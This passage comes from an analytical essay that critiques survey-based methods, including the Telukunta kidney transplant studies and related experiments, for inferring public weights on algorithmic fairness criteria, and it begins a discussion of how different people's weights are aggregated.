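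Some researchers ask about individual people instead of error rates. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), judges are shown three people at a time and say which of two is more similar to the third, and an algorithm uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a measure of similarity from the answers. Such questions are probably easier for someone without statistical training. But the learned measure indicates which people a predictor should treat alike and contains no weights on predictive equality or predictive parity, so it would not settle the dispute between the patient and the surgeon.

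## Inferring weights from fairness ratings: the kidney transplant studies

Researchers can also show people a single predictor's outputs and ask how fair it is. Ratings are quick to collect, and researchers don't have to ask about predictors that no hospital would use. But some people rate more generously than others, a difference that would cancel out if they chose between two options instead. Telukunta and colleagues used ratings in two studies of kidney transplant software, published in 2024 and 2025.

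### Two predictors and ten cases

The 2024 study is about the predictor of kidney acceptance from the earlier examples. Its developers trained it on matches from 2014 to 2018, and it reached 96% accuracy in their tests.

The 2025 study is about a tool that surgeons already use. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which leads organ matching in the United States, introduced it in January 2023. When a surgeon is considering a kidney for a patient, the tool predicts how long the patient would wait for a better one and how likely the patient is to die before it comes. The tool's only demographic input is age, which it uses to predict the risk of death. In a 2022 pilot with 15 transplant programmes, the share of offers that surgeons accepted rose from 16.8% to 19.7%.

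Both surveys consisted of ten cases, each with a deceased donor and ten potential recipients, one or two of whom had received a kidney from that donor. A table listed each patient's age, race, gender, expected survival after a transplant and distance from the transplant centre, along with the tool's predictions and the surgeon's decision. Respondents rated the tool from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair) on its treatment of older and younger patients, of women and men, and of Black patients and everyone else. The 2024 survey also asked for an overall rating, but the published weights come from the other three questions.

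Telukunta and colleagues recruited 85 people in December 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Respondents earned $11.58 an hour and took 20 minutes on average, which came to about $330 in total. They had about two minutes per case to read a table of 70 or 80 entries and give their ratings. They were younger and better educated than the American population, and only 6% were over 60, so about five people in that age group contributed views on the treatment of older patients. The team planned to survey surgeons, procurement staff and patients later, according to Missouri S&T's *“Fairness” in Kidney Allocation* (2024), a page of project news.

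The two papers probably describe the same panel. They give the same month, number of recruits, pay and average duration, and their demographic tables match in every row. The 2024 paper excludes eight people with technical problems and two who failed attention checks, which leaves 75. The 2025 paper mentions only the two failed checks and reports 83 remaining participants, but Telukunta and colleagues fit their model to 75. Neither paper explains the overlap. The second study therefore provides only weak independent confirmation of the first.

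### From a table of patients to a rating

A preprint of the 2024 paper contains an example case with ten apparently invented patients, two under 50 and eight over 50. The predictor gives all but one of them, an older patient, an acceptance probability of at least 0.5, which counts as a prediction of acceptance. The surgeon gives the kidney to one of the younger patients. Telukunta and colleagues score each criterion as the younger group's rate minus the older group's, which in this case gives the following.

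| Criterion | Younger patients | Older patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.125 |
| Predictive parity | 1 of 2 | 0 of 7 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy equality | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Predictive equality | 1 of 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.125 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 of 1 | 0 of 0 | undefined |
| Misclassification rate | 0 of 1 | 0 of 0 | undefined |

(The misclassification rate here is the false negative rate.)

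The model assumes that each respondent works out these scores, at least subconsciously, and adds them up using personal weights, as in the additive model. A sum $\psi$ of 0 means completely fair, and a sum of 1 or $-1$ means completely unfair. The model takes the absolute value of the sum and divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal bins, so a value below 1/7 gives a rating of 7 and a value above 6/7 gives a rating of 1. With the undefined scores left out, the weights the study eventually estimated for age give $\psi = 0.23$ in this case, which corresponds to a rating of 6. A respondent who cared only about predictive parity would have $\psi = 0.5$ and give a rating of 4.

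Real respondents are less consistent, so the model adds noise in two steps. First, the respondent's evaluation varies randomly around $\psi$, and $u_i$ is the probability that it falls in the bin for rating $i$. Then a logit formula turns these seven probabilities into the chance of each answer:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} e^{\lambda u_j}}.$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more often the respondent gives the most likely rating. The formula for the first step, as Telukunta and colleagues write it, oddly gives a predictor with $\psi = 1$ a median evaluation of only 0.46 in magnitude, which corresponds to a rating of 4.

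Because the bins are the same for everyone, the model also cannot represent a generous rater. Suppose someone cares only about predictive parity but considers a gap of 0.5 minor and gives the example a 6. The model can fit that rating only by moving weight to criteria with smaller gaps. Someone who gave a 6 because they had not noticed the gap would get the same weights.

### One weight vector for everybody

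Telukunta and colleagues estimate a single weight vector for the whole group, not one for each person. Their algorithm, Social Aggregation of Fairness Feedback, uses projected gradient descent to search for the vector whose predicted ratings come closest to everyone's answers. It starts from random weights, predicts the rating for each case and measures the squared error. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A step can make a weight negative or change the total, so the algorithm replaces the result with the nearest valid weight vector. For example, (0.5, 0.6, −0.1) becomes (0.45, 0.55, 0).

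The squared error determines what happens to disagreement. In the 2025 version, the predicted rating $\tilde s_m$ for case $m$ is a single number from 1 to 7. If $s_{n,m}$ is the rating from respondent $n$ and $\bar s_m$ is the mean rating of the case, then

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_{n,m}-\tilde s_m)^2 = (\bar s_m-\tilde s_m)^2 + \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_{n,m}-\bar s_m)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the respondents disagree and does not depend on the weights, so only the mean rating of each case can affect the result. If half the respondents answer 1 and half answer 7, the algorithm learns the same weights as it would if everybody answered 4.

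In the 2024 version, the prediction is a list of seven probabilities. The formula makes sense if each rating is also coded as a list, with a one for the chosen answer and zeros elsewhere. The weights then depend on the share of respondents who choose each rating, so a split between 1 and 7 differs from a consensus on 4. But the algorithm still cannot use information about who gave each rating. If the shares match, it produces the same weights whether the same minority objects in case after case or different people object each time.

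Both papers call the approach a mixed logit model. In economics, that term usually means a model that estimates how weights vary across people. The papers describe respondents as having individual weights, but the algorithm replaces these with one common vector.

Telukunta and colleagues show the effect in simulations with artificial respondents whose weights they knew. When every respondent cared only about independence, the algorithm gave it a weight of about 0.95. When 33% cared only about independence, 33% only about separation and 34% only about sufficiency, the favoured criterion changed from run to run. They attribute this to the lack of a clear majority, which leaves several weight vectors with nearly the same error.

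A single case shows how such ties arise. Suppose its scores on the three criteria are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the three camps rate it 7, 4 and 1, with a mean close to 4. Equal weights give $\psi = 0.5$ and a predicted rating of 4, but so do weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5), which ignore the middle criterion, and (0, 1, 0), which use only that criterion. More cases narrow the choice, but since the 2025 model predicts only whole numbers, a range of weights can still fit equally well. The vector that the algorithm returns then depends on its starting point, which is a serious weakness in a method for combining the views of people who disagree.

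The 2024 algorithm has a different problem with its starting point. In simulations, the error fell steadily from random starting weights, but Telukunta and colleagues report that the algorithm did not converge as desired from equal weights of 1/6 each. They do not explain why. Equal weights should have been among the easiest starting points, because they drew the artificial respondents' preferences at random, which made the average preference close to equal weights.

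The artificial respondents in the simulations answered according to the logit model, so a good fit was to be expected. Both papers nevertheless treat the low error as evidence that the model describes people's preferences. Another problem is that the error measures how well the algorithm reproduces ratings, and the tied vectors above show that it can do so with the wrong weights.

### The weights for the acceptance predictor

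The 2024 survey produced these weights.

| Criterion | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy equality | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that accuracy equality and predictive equality are the critical criteria for the public. The predictor shows little bias on either, so they conclude that respondents see it as reasonably fair. It does badly on equal opportunity, with scores of about −0.5 for age and 0.46 for gender, but that criterion's weight is close to zero.

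High ratings, whatever the reason for them, could also explain this pattern, because the algorithm would have to move weight from criteria with large gaps to those with small ones. A criterion with a score of zero adds nothing to $\psi$ whatever its weight, so the ratings hardly constrain how the weight is divided among criteria with scores near zero. Predictive parity also has an average score near zero, yet its weight for age is 0, while that of accuracy equality is 0.45. The table doesn't include margins of error or results from other starting points, which would show whether such differences are stable.

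Another problem is that scores with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a predictor scores +0.4 on one criterion and −0.4 on another, and a respondent gives each a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is zero, so the model predicts a rating of 7. Many respondents would count the two large gaps as two problems, though some could conceivably regard them as compensating each other, since one favours younger patients and the other favours older ones. A model that dropped the signs before adding would predict a rating of 5.

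One pair of criteria cancels by definition. The misclassification rate is one minus the rate in equal opportunity, so whenever both groups include an acceptance, the two scores are exact opposites. Together they contribute

$$(w_{EO}-w_{MR})\,\phi_{EO}$$

to the sum, where $w_{EO}$ and $w_{MR}$ are their weights. Only the difference between the weights affects the ratings. A respondent who cared about nothing but missed acceptances, and split the weight equally between the two names for them, would rate every predictor as completely fair. The low weights on both criteria therefore cannot show that the public does not care about missed acceptances.

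The equal opportunity score has an even more basic problem, as the example case shows. If only one of ten patients receives a kidney, one of the two groups has no acceptances, so its rate is undefined. If two patients receive kidneys, both rates are defined only when those patients belong to different groups, and each rate is then either 0 or 1. So within a single case, the score is either undefined or equal to −1, 0 or 1.

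Telukunta and colleagues do not explain how they handle undefined rates. If their program counts them as zero, a correctly predicted acceptance scores 1 when the patient is young and −1 when the patient is old. The score would then depend mostly on which group got the kidney, and a score of −0.5 for age could just mean that most of the kidneys went to older patients.

The other rates are defined more often but are unreliable in such small groups. Suppose a predictor is right half the time for everyone, and a case has two younger and eight older patients. Chance alone then produces an average accuracy gap of 0.32 in either direction. Fairness audits face the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of disparity are too high on average when some groups are small. The case studies in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that small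 groups often leave too much uncertainty for any firm statement about unfairness, and *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that small samples can hide disparities as well as exaggerate them. Those papers are about judging a predictor, but in the kidney studies the algorithm also infers what people value from the noisy gaps, so errors in the gaps lead to errors in the inferred weights.

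Larger cases would give more reliable rates, but respondents already had 70 entries to read in two minutes. Researchers could instead show each group's totals over hundreds of patients, but this would mean presenting the conditional probabilities that made participants uncomfortable in the breast cancer study.

### The weights for the UNOS tool

The UNOS tool predicts waiting times and probabilities of death, so there are no positive predictions to count. Telukunta and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of predictions in the two groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. They define one score each for independence, separation and sufficiency, with the surgeon's decision as the outcome.

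For independence and separation, they add the divergence for waiting time to the divergence for the risk of death, which assumes that the predictions are independent. This is doubtful, because a longer wait leaves more time to die. In the paper's example case the two have a correlation of about 0.7, so the sum partly counts the same difference twice. Small groups are also a problem, because the method fits a Weibull distribution, a curve with two parameters, to each set of predictions. One or two transplanted patients per case are too few to fit this curve for both groups.

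The next table gives the average divergence over the ten cases, followed by the estimated weight.

| Attribute | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.09; weight 0.29 | 0.30; weight 0.31 | 0.01; weight 0.40 | 7 |
| Race | 0.13; weight 0.14 | 0.23; weight 0.44 | 0.02; weight 0.42 | 7 |
| Age | 4.10; weight 0.27 | 3.66; weight 0.39 | 1.08; weight 0.34 | 1 |

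Separation and sufficiency, the two criteria that take the surgeon's decision into account, have a combined weight of 0.71 for gender, 0.73 for age and 0.86 for race. If all three criteria were weighted equally, these two would get 0.67, so only the result for race is far from equal weights. Telukunta and colleagues nevertheless report a strong preference for the two criteria, and they take it as a sign that respondents clearly understood that surgeons decide after seeing the predictions. A low weight on independence, the third criterion, is weak evidence that respondents understood this.

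If the weights described lasting attitudes, similar criteria should have similar weights in both studies. Predictive parity has a weight of at most 0.10 in the first study, but sufficiency, the family it belongs to, has a weight between 0.34 and 0.42 in the second. Statistical parity counts most for race in the first study, while independence counts least for race in the second. The studies used different tools and scores, so these reversals do not prove that anyone was inconsistent, but they do not support the idea that the algorithm has found stable values.

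The studies show that the procedure is practical. Members of the public can rate ten cases in 20 minutes for about four dollars each, and an algorithm can turn their answers into weights. To show that respondents hold those weights, researchers would have to fit the model to some cases, predict the ratings of others, and check that the predictions beat a simple guess such as the average rating. The kidney papers report no such test, though the breast cancer study at least asked its participants fifteen further questions.

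### The verdict on age

The ratings of 7, 7 and 1 in the last table come from the model. Neither paper reports the average ratings people gave, so the claim that the public finds the UNOS tool unfair to older patients depends on the model's calculations.

The 2025 model rescales the divergences before adding them up. Within each case, the score on criterion $l$ becomes

$$\bar\phi_l = \frac{\phi^{\max}-\phi_l}{\phi^{\max}-\phi^{\min}},$$

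where $\phi^{\max}$ and $\phi^{\min}$ are the largest and smallest of the three divergences. The criterion with the largest gap now has a score of 0, and the one with the smallest gap has a score of 1. But the model still treats a sum near 0 as fair and a sum near 1 as unfair, so the scale runs backwards. A respondent who cared only about the worst gap would have to call the tool completely fair.

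The rescaling also removes the absolute size of the divergences, so reversing the formula would not be enough. Divergences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 produce the same scores as divergences of 1, 2 and 3. Respondents could not express the view that a tool treats men and women nearly alike but treats old and young very differently.

The published numbers let us check whether the rescaling was used. The table below applies the reported weights to the average divergences, with and without rescaling. We assume little noise, so the predicted rating is the one whose bin contains $\psi$.

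| Attribute | Rescaled $\psi$ | Rating | Unscaled $\psi$ | Rating | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.61 | 3 | 0.12 | 7 | 7 |
| Race | 0.49 | 4 | 0.13 | 7 | 7 |
| Age | 0.40 | 5 | 2.90 | off the scale | 1 |

With rescaling, age comes out as the fairest of the three. Working case by case rather than with averages would still not produce the reported ratings. In every case, some criterion has a rescaled score of exactly 1, and the smallest weight for gender is 0.29. So $\psi$ is at least 0.29, and the rating for gender cannot be higher than 5. The same reasoning rules out a rating of 1 for age. Only very strong noise would change this, because it can make the extreme ratings the most likely.

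The numbers match the published ratings if the scores are not rescaled and a sum above 1 counts as completely unfair. The paper's formula for adjusting the weights also uses the unscaled scores, so the program may have skipped the rescaling.

If it did, the respondents' ratings had little effect on the verdict on age. All three average divergences for age are above 1, so every possible weight vector gives a sum above 1 and a predicted rating of 1. The verdict would be the same even if all 75 respondents had answered 7. Telukunta and colleagues also attribute the predicted rating to the high divergences. The tool does make very different predictions for older and younger patients, as expected when age is an input. The respondents' unpublished ratings could show directly whether they minded this difference.

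The authors nevertheless accept that the public considers the tool unfair by age, but argue that the public lacks the clinical context. Age is one of the strongest predictors of death on the waiting list and of results after a transplant, and the scores used in organ allocation already take it into account. The authors therefore advise UNOS to explain to the public why predictions differ by age, and do not suggest changing the tool.

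On race, however, they treat the high weights on separation and sufficiency as a reason for UNOS to keep both gaps small, to maintain public trust. Both recommendations may be right, but the weights alone cannot justify deferring to what the authors take to be public opinion on race while overriding it on medical grounds for age. The survey could have tested their explanation by giving half the respondents the clinical evidence on age before they rated the tool. If the ratings for age had then risen, lack of information would have been a plausible cause.

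Other accounts from the same project are also hard to reconcile. Missouri S&T's summary of an April 2024 talk states that the AI system "was deemed fair". An undated Missouri S&T post, *Bridging Algorithmic Fairness and Human Perception in AI for Transplant*, reports that many of 85 Prolific participants felt the outcomes were unfair even when the model met technical fairness standards. That analysis used a different kind of answer: whether participants agreed or disagreed with the system's decisions. The group had proposed this approach in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (2023). The post does not identify the predictor or give any figures, so the two findings may concern different tools. It also describes the project's goal as learning from stakeholders' experience and values instead of simply educating them, which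 seems inconsistent with the advice to UNOS on age.

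## What surveys and interviews show about people's fairness judgements

The kidney studies assume that respondents have weights that an algorithm can find. If they do, they should favour the same criteria when researchers ask the question differently, and they should usually give the same answer when asked the same question again. They should also accept a loss on one criterion for a large enough gain on another. Experiments and interviews since 2019 give reasons to doubt each of these predictions.

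### Two early experiments

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the single fairness criterion that best matches each person's choices. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each question showed ten invented people of different races and genders, the true outcome for each, and the predictions of two algorithms with equal overall accuracy. Participants chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory and explained why. One hundred people answered questions about predicting crime and one hundred about predicting skin cancer.

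A program chose each question from 9,262 possibilities. It started by assigning equal probabilities to four criteria the participant might hold, and updated them after each answer. It then picked the question that would best distinguish between the criteria that were still plausible. In simulations, about 20 questions were enough, compared with at least 600 when questions were chosen at random. A participant was matched to a criterion when its probability rose above 80%.

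In a follow-up with 50 people per scenario, the researchers took statistical parity off the list and added two other criteria.

| Matched criterion | Crime | Cancer | Crime, second list | Cancer, second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% | not listed | not listed |
| Accuracy equality | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Equal opportunity | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
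| Predictive equality | not listed | not listed | 32% | 18% |
| Equal false omission rates | not listed | not listed | 0% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

(The false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that turn out wrong.)

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that statistical parity best captures people's idea of fairness, and they take the many non-matches in the follow-up as support. But the matches also depend a lot on which criteria are listed. In the crime scenario, only 20% of the first sample failed to match statistical parity, yet 50% of the second sample matched some other criterion. If the two samples were alike, at least 30% of people would match statistical parity under the first list and something else under the second. The probabilities only compare the listed criteria with each other, so a match doesn't mean that the criterion fits well. The method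 also has no category for people who divide their weight between two criteria.

Separate questions tested how much accuracy people would give up for equality. The first algorithm was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, the second for 92% and 90%, and the third for 86% of both. The third is less accurate than the first even for women, so anyone who chose it over the first accepted lower accuracy for both groups in exchange for equality. Participants put more weight on accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted flu symptoms, and more for prison sentences than for bail. So the weight on fairness relative to accuracy, which Hiranandani and colleagues call $\lambda$, seems to depend on the stakes.

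In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers about models for deciding who gets bail. Each participant compared two models, each of which had a fairness property the other lacked. In one pair, the first model was equally accurate for Black and white defendants but wrongly denied bail to 45% of one group and 24% of the other. The second wrongly denied bail to 35% of both groups, but its predictions were right 79% of the time for one group and 53% for the other. The researchers tested all six pairings of four properties: accuracy equality, predictive equality, statistical parity, and not using race as an input. They also varied which group was worse off, which made twelve versions, each seen by only about 40 people.

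In the pair just described, when white defendants were worse off, 54% of participants preferred predictive equality and 15% preferred accuracy equality. When Black defendants were worse off, the figures were 57% and 18%. The rest were unsure. If only these two criteria count and judgements are additive, the models tie at a weight of $0.26/(0.26+0.21) = 0.55$ on predictive equality, so just over half the participants were above that point. Each person saw only one pair, so nothing more can be inferred about anyone's weights. Nine of the twelve versions showed no statistically significant preference, and at least 24% of participants favoured each side.

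Some answers do not fit a weighted sum of gaps. In Harrison and colleagues' study, 39% of participants rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased but also at most somewhat fair. One explained that wrongly denying bail to 35% of both groups was still a high error rate. A sum of gaps gives that model a perfect score on predictive equality. The formula of Hiranandani and colleagues can represent the objection because it has a separate term for overall errors. The direction of a gap may also matter. When a model ignored race and more Black than white defendants got bail, 81% called it mostly or completely fair, compared with 51% when white defendants had the advantage. The difference was not statistically significant in samples of this size, but absolute gaps could not represent it even if it were real.

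The two experiments gave different results on statistical parity. When white defendants were worse off, 47% of Harrison and colleagues' participants preferred predictive equality to statistical parity and only 16% preferred the reverse. There was no significant preference when Black defendants were worse off. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment's display favoured statistical parity. It showed ten people, so participants could easily count the positive predictions in each group, but to compare false positive rates they had to pick out the relevant people, count the errors among them and divide. Harrison and colleagues' own survey showed the calculated rates as bars.

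This can only be part of the explanation. Srivastava and colleagues also tried a version that calculated every measure for the participants, with 20 people per scenario. Statistical parity still matched the answers of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. The wording may also have contributed, since one survey asked which algorithm was more discriminatory and the other asked which model people would choose. The bail ratings show that people distinguish between an unbiased model and a fair one.

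### Different criteria for different features

In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 30 people without AI expertise each spent nearly two hours with a model that predicts whether loan applicants are good credit risks, using 20 features such as age, savings and whether the applicant has a telephone. Participants chose which features the model should not discriminate by, a fairness criterion for each, and a threshold for the most unfairness they would accept. The software explained eight criteria in plain language and also let participants define their own. The analysis covers 26 participants and leaves out four who judged the model by whether it used the right information about ability to repay, rather than by its outcomes.

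The participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a criterion. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 pairs. This criterion requires that a prediction stay the same if one feature of a person changes and everything else about them does not. Criteria that participants devised themselves came next with 28 pairs, followed by equal opportunity with 20, and nobody chose statistical parity.

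Twenty of the 26 people chose different criteria for different features. One person chose equal opportunity for foreign workers but consistency, the requirement that similar applicants get similar predictions, for credit history. For gender, the same person chose conditional statistical parity, which compares the groups only among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. People's reasons were often specific to the feature. Several thought that age or having a telephone was irrelevant to a loan, so changing it should not change the prediction. For foreign workers, some wanted equal treatment for good and bad credit risks alike, so they chose separation. A single weight vector over criteria cannot describe someone whose choice depends on the feature, though one vector per feature might. The kidney studies allowed for this by estimating separate weights for age, gender and race.

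Statistical parity matched the judgements of 80% of people in one study, but nobody favoured it in another. The studies differed in their decisions, samples and criteria on offer, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. People's beliefs about the cause of a gap between groups may be one factor, since someone who thinks one group really is at higher risk might reject statistical parity in that case and support it in others.

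The thresholds were strict. On average, participants accepted a deviation of 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for separation by foreign-worker status, whereas the 80% rule allows 20%. But participants did not have to say how many correct predictions, or how much fairness by some other feature, they would give up to meet these thresholds.

### Criteria that people invent

Participants in that study started from a predefined list of criteria. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) used the same credit data but first asked 18 people to say in their own words what fairness meant to them, and only then introduced the eight standard criteria as examples. The participants turned their ideas into 47 measurable criteria using software, with help from a researcher where the software fell short.

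| Kind of criterion | Number | Participants who made one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard outcome criterion | 15 | 8 |
| Combination of standard criteria | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome criterion | 6 | 5 |
| New procedural criterion | 18 | 12 |

A procedural criterion restricts how the model reaches its predictions. Ten of the 18 exclude features such as gender or telephone from the model's training, and the others limit how much a feature may influence the predictions. For example, one participant wanted gender and age to have no influence and credit history to have the most.

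A survey that offered only the eight standard criteria would have missed 24 of the 47, and could have captured another eight only by combining criteria. Weights on gaps between groups cannot replace the procedural criteria, because a model trained without gender can still produce a large gap between men and women if other features are correlated with gender, and a model that uses gender can produce a small one.

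Three of the new outcome criteria limit the false negative rate, here the share of good credit risks that the model rejects. Engineers routinely use this measure, but it was not among the eight examples. It concerns the level of error rather than a gap between groups, as did the complaint about wrongly denying bail to 35% of everyone. Other new criteria compare narrower groups, for instance foreign workers and other workers who all have bad credit and want a short loan.

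The proportions would probably change with a different procedure. Before asking about fairness, the researchers explained the model's features and how much each one counted, which may have led people to think about which features it should use. The software also had a section for procedural rules. So 24 out of 47 shows that the omissions can be large, but it is not an estimate of what a typical survey misses.

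How participants set priorities matters even more for inferring weights. The software let them give each part of a combined criterion a weight between 0 and 1, but all eight combinations used "and" instead, so a model passes only if it meets every part. Thirteen people also set priorities among their separate criteria. Eight of them required a certain number to pass, including two who required all of them, and the other five required only the most important ones to pass. These people could have traded criteria off against each other but chose pass marks instead. Eighteen people is a small sample, but the additive model assumes that everyone makes such trade-offs.

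### Answers that change

The best evidence on the stability of people's judgements comes from choices between kidney patients. These studies measure the weight people put on patients' characteristics, so the exact figures may not apply to fairness criteria. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled. The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people.

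On pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. People took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, so carelessness does not seem to be the cause. Changes were most common when a person's estimated weights made the two patients nearly equal. The logit model predicts this, so unstable answers are compatible with stable weights. They are still a problem in practice, because answers on close pairs reveal the most about a person's weights.

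To see whether the weights themselves changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. The small gap exaggerates how much people differ from themselves across sessions, relative to how much they differ from each other, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Those models had up to ten times as much data and so were less noisy.

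The sessions agreed on 89% of pairs for an artificial respondent who applied a fixed rule perfectly. Agreement was lower for real people, and the researchers take this as evidence that people change how they decide. However, random errors around constant weights would also lower agreement, and the artificial respondent made no errors.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of change. The study followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers to repeated pairs varied 6% to 20% of the time. The longer the interval between two sessions, the less their fitted models agreed. Random errors alone would not produce this pattern unless they became more frequent over time. Some people came to rely on fewer characteristics as the study went on, while others just seemed inconsistent.

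Asking more questions averages out the errors if a person's weights are constant. If the weights change, the average may describe a view the person never held, and the analyst has to decide which session's answers to use. When a person ends up using fewer characteristics, their choices alone cannot show whether they have worked out what matters to them or are tired of the survey.

People also change their minds as they learn about the problem. In the 26-person credit study, ten participants revised their order of priority after exploring the criteria, usually by moving one feature. Fairness criteria are new to most people, so some respondents are probably still forming their views during the survey meant to measure them.

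### Rules of thumb and the additive model

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans to talk through similar choices between kidney patients. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and four changed an opinion during the interview. Ten described treating a characteristic in ways that a constant weight cannot express, such as applying a threshold. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients live five to ten years on dialysis. Others cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many, whereas an additive model counts the step from two dependants to three as much as the step from none to one.

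Thresholds cause a similar problem when the options are predictors. Suppose a respondent rejects any kidney predictor with a gap above 0.20 and, among the rest, picks the one with the smallest gap in predictive equality. We can add to the earlier two versions a Version 3, which raises the older group's false positive rate only to 0.10.

| Predictor | Predictive equality gap | Predictive parity gap | Passes? |
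|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.15 | 0 | yes |
| Version 2 | 0 | 0.30 | no |
| Version 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | yes |

The respondent chooses Version 1 over Version 2, which under the additive model requires a weight on predictive equality below 0.67. They also choose Version 3 over Version 1, which requires a weight above 0.73. No weight fits both answers, although the respondent has followed the rule perfectly. If an analyst fits the logit model to one answer for each of the three pairs and allows only non-negative weights, the best estimate of the weight on predictive equality is zero, even though this criterion decides every choice between predictors that pass.

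A richer formula can help: a power mean with a very low $p$, which ranks options by their worst score, happens to reproduce all three choices. But other rules of thumb lead to choices that no formula can reproduce by giving each option a score. Several interviewees ignored small differences to simplify a decision. Someone might, for example, ignore a one-year difference in waiting time and favour the patient with more dependants, but otherwise give the kidney to whoever has waited longer. Suppose patient A has waited five years and has no dependants, B has waited four years and has one, and C has waited three years and has two. This person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No set of scores can produce this cycle, so the analyst would have to treat at least one sincere answer as a mistake.

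The additive model may still predict most answers correctly when people follow these rules, especially if one option is clearly better. But it is risky to read the weights as a person's values, or to use them for options near a threshold that the model does not include.

### Numbers and reasons

Forced choices produce a number for everyone, including people who don't use weights. Interviews can reveal the rule behind a choice, but 20 interviews are weak evidence of how common that rule is, and people may describe their own decisions inaccurately. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to score each characteristic, and found differences between these scores and the importance inferred from their choices. It would be sensible to interview people first, use their answers to build the list of criteria and the formula, and then test both on repeated choices by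 a larger group.

Better measurement would not show that the resulting weights are right. Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but also argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of fairness and that their views can serve as a kind of ground truth for the mathematics.

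The demand to leave out a feature shows why neither method is enough. Some participants in the 18-person credit study wanted gender kept out of the model because they expected its use to lead to discrimination. If removing gender widened the gap between men and women, the analyst could not both follow their rule and serve its purpose. Participants in the bail survey faced a similar choice between a model that ignored race but had unequal outcomes and one that used race and equalised them. They showed no significant preference, and at least 24% favoured each model. Most of those who said they favoured a model because it did not use race seem to have assumed that race then played no part in its predictions, which may be false when other inputs are correlated with race. An analyst would have to decide whether to count the choice they made or the one they might have made if they had known this.

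## Combining different people's weights: rules and impossibility results

Even if survey respondents have stable weights and the analyst has measured them without error, the hospital still has to get from many weight vectors to one decision when those weights differ. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can lead to different predictors.

### Three stages at which to combine

An analyst can pool everyone's raw answers and fit one model to them. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a weight vector for each person, then either combine the vectors, for instance by averaging, or use each vector to rank the final options and hold a vote over the rankings.

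For the three judges with weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 on predictive equality, a vote selects Version 2 of the kidney predictor and the mean weight selects Version 1. Fitting one model to their pooled answers can select either version, depending on the questions. Suppose the analyst asks each judge to choose between options A and B in five pairs. A has a gap only in predictive equality, B has a gap only in predictive parity, and the two gaps add up to 0.5. The options tie at weights on predictive equality of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so in every pair the two judges at 0.7 choose B and the judge at 0.1 chooses A. This split stays the same while B's gap triples from 0.1 to 0.3, as if no judge minded that gap. The logit model with non-negative weights therefore fits best with a weight of 1 on predictive equality, which is higher than any judge's own weight, and the hospital gets Version 2.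 If the analyst instead spreads the tie points evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting weight is 0.5 and the hospital gets Version 1.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

With three criteria, even the vote can fail. Suppose policies A, B and C score (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) on three criteria, where higher is better. Each of three people gives a different criterion a weight of 0.8 and the other two a weight of 0.1 each.

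| Weights | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
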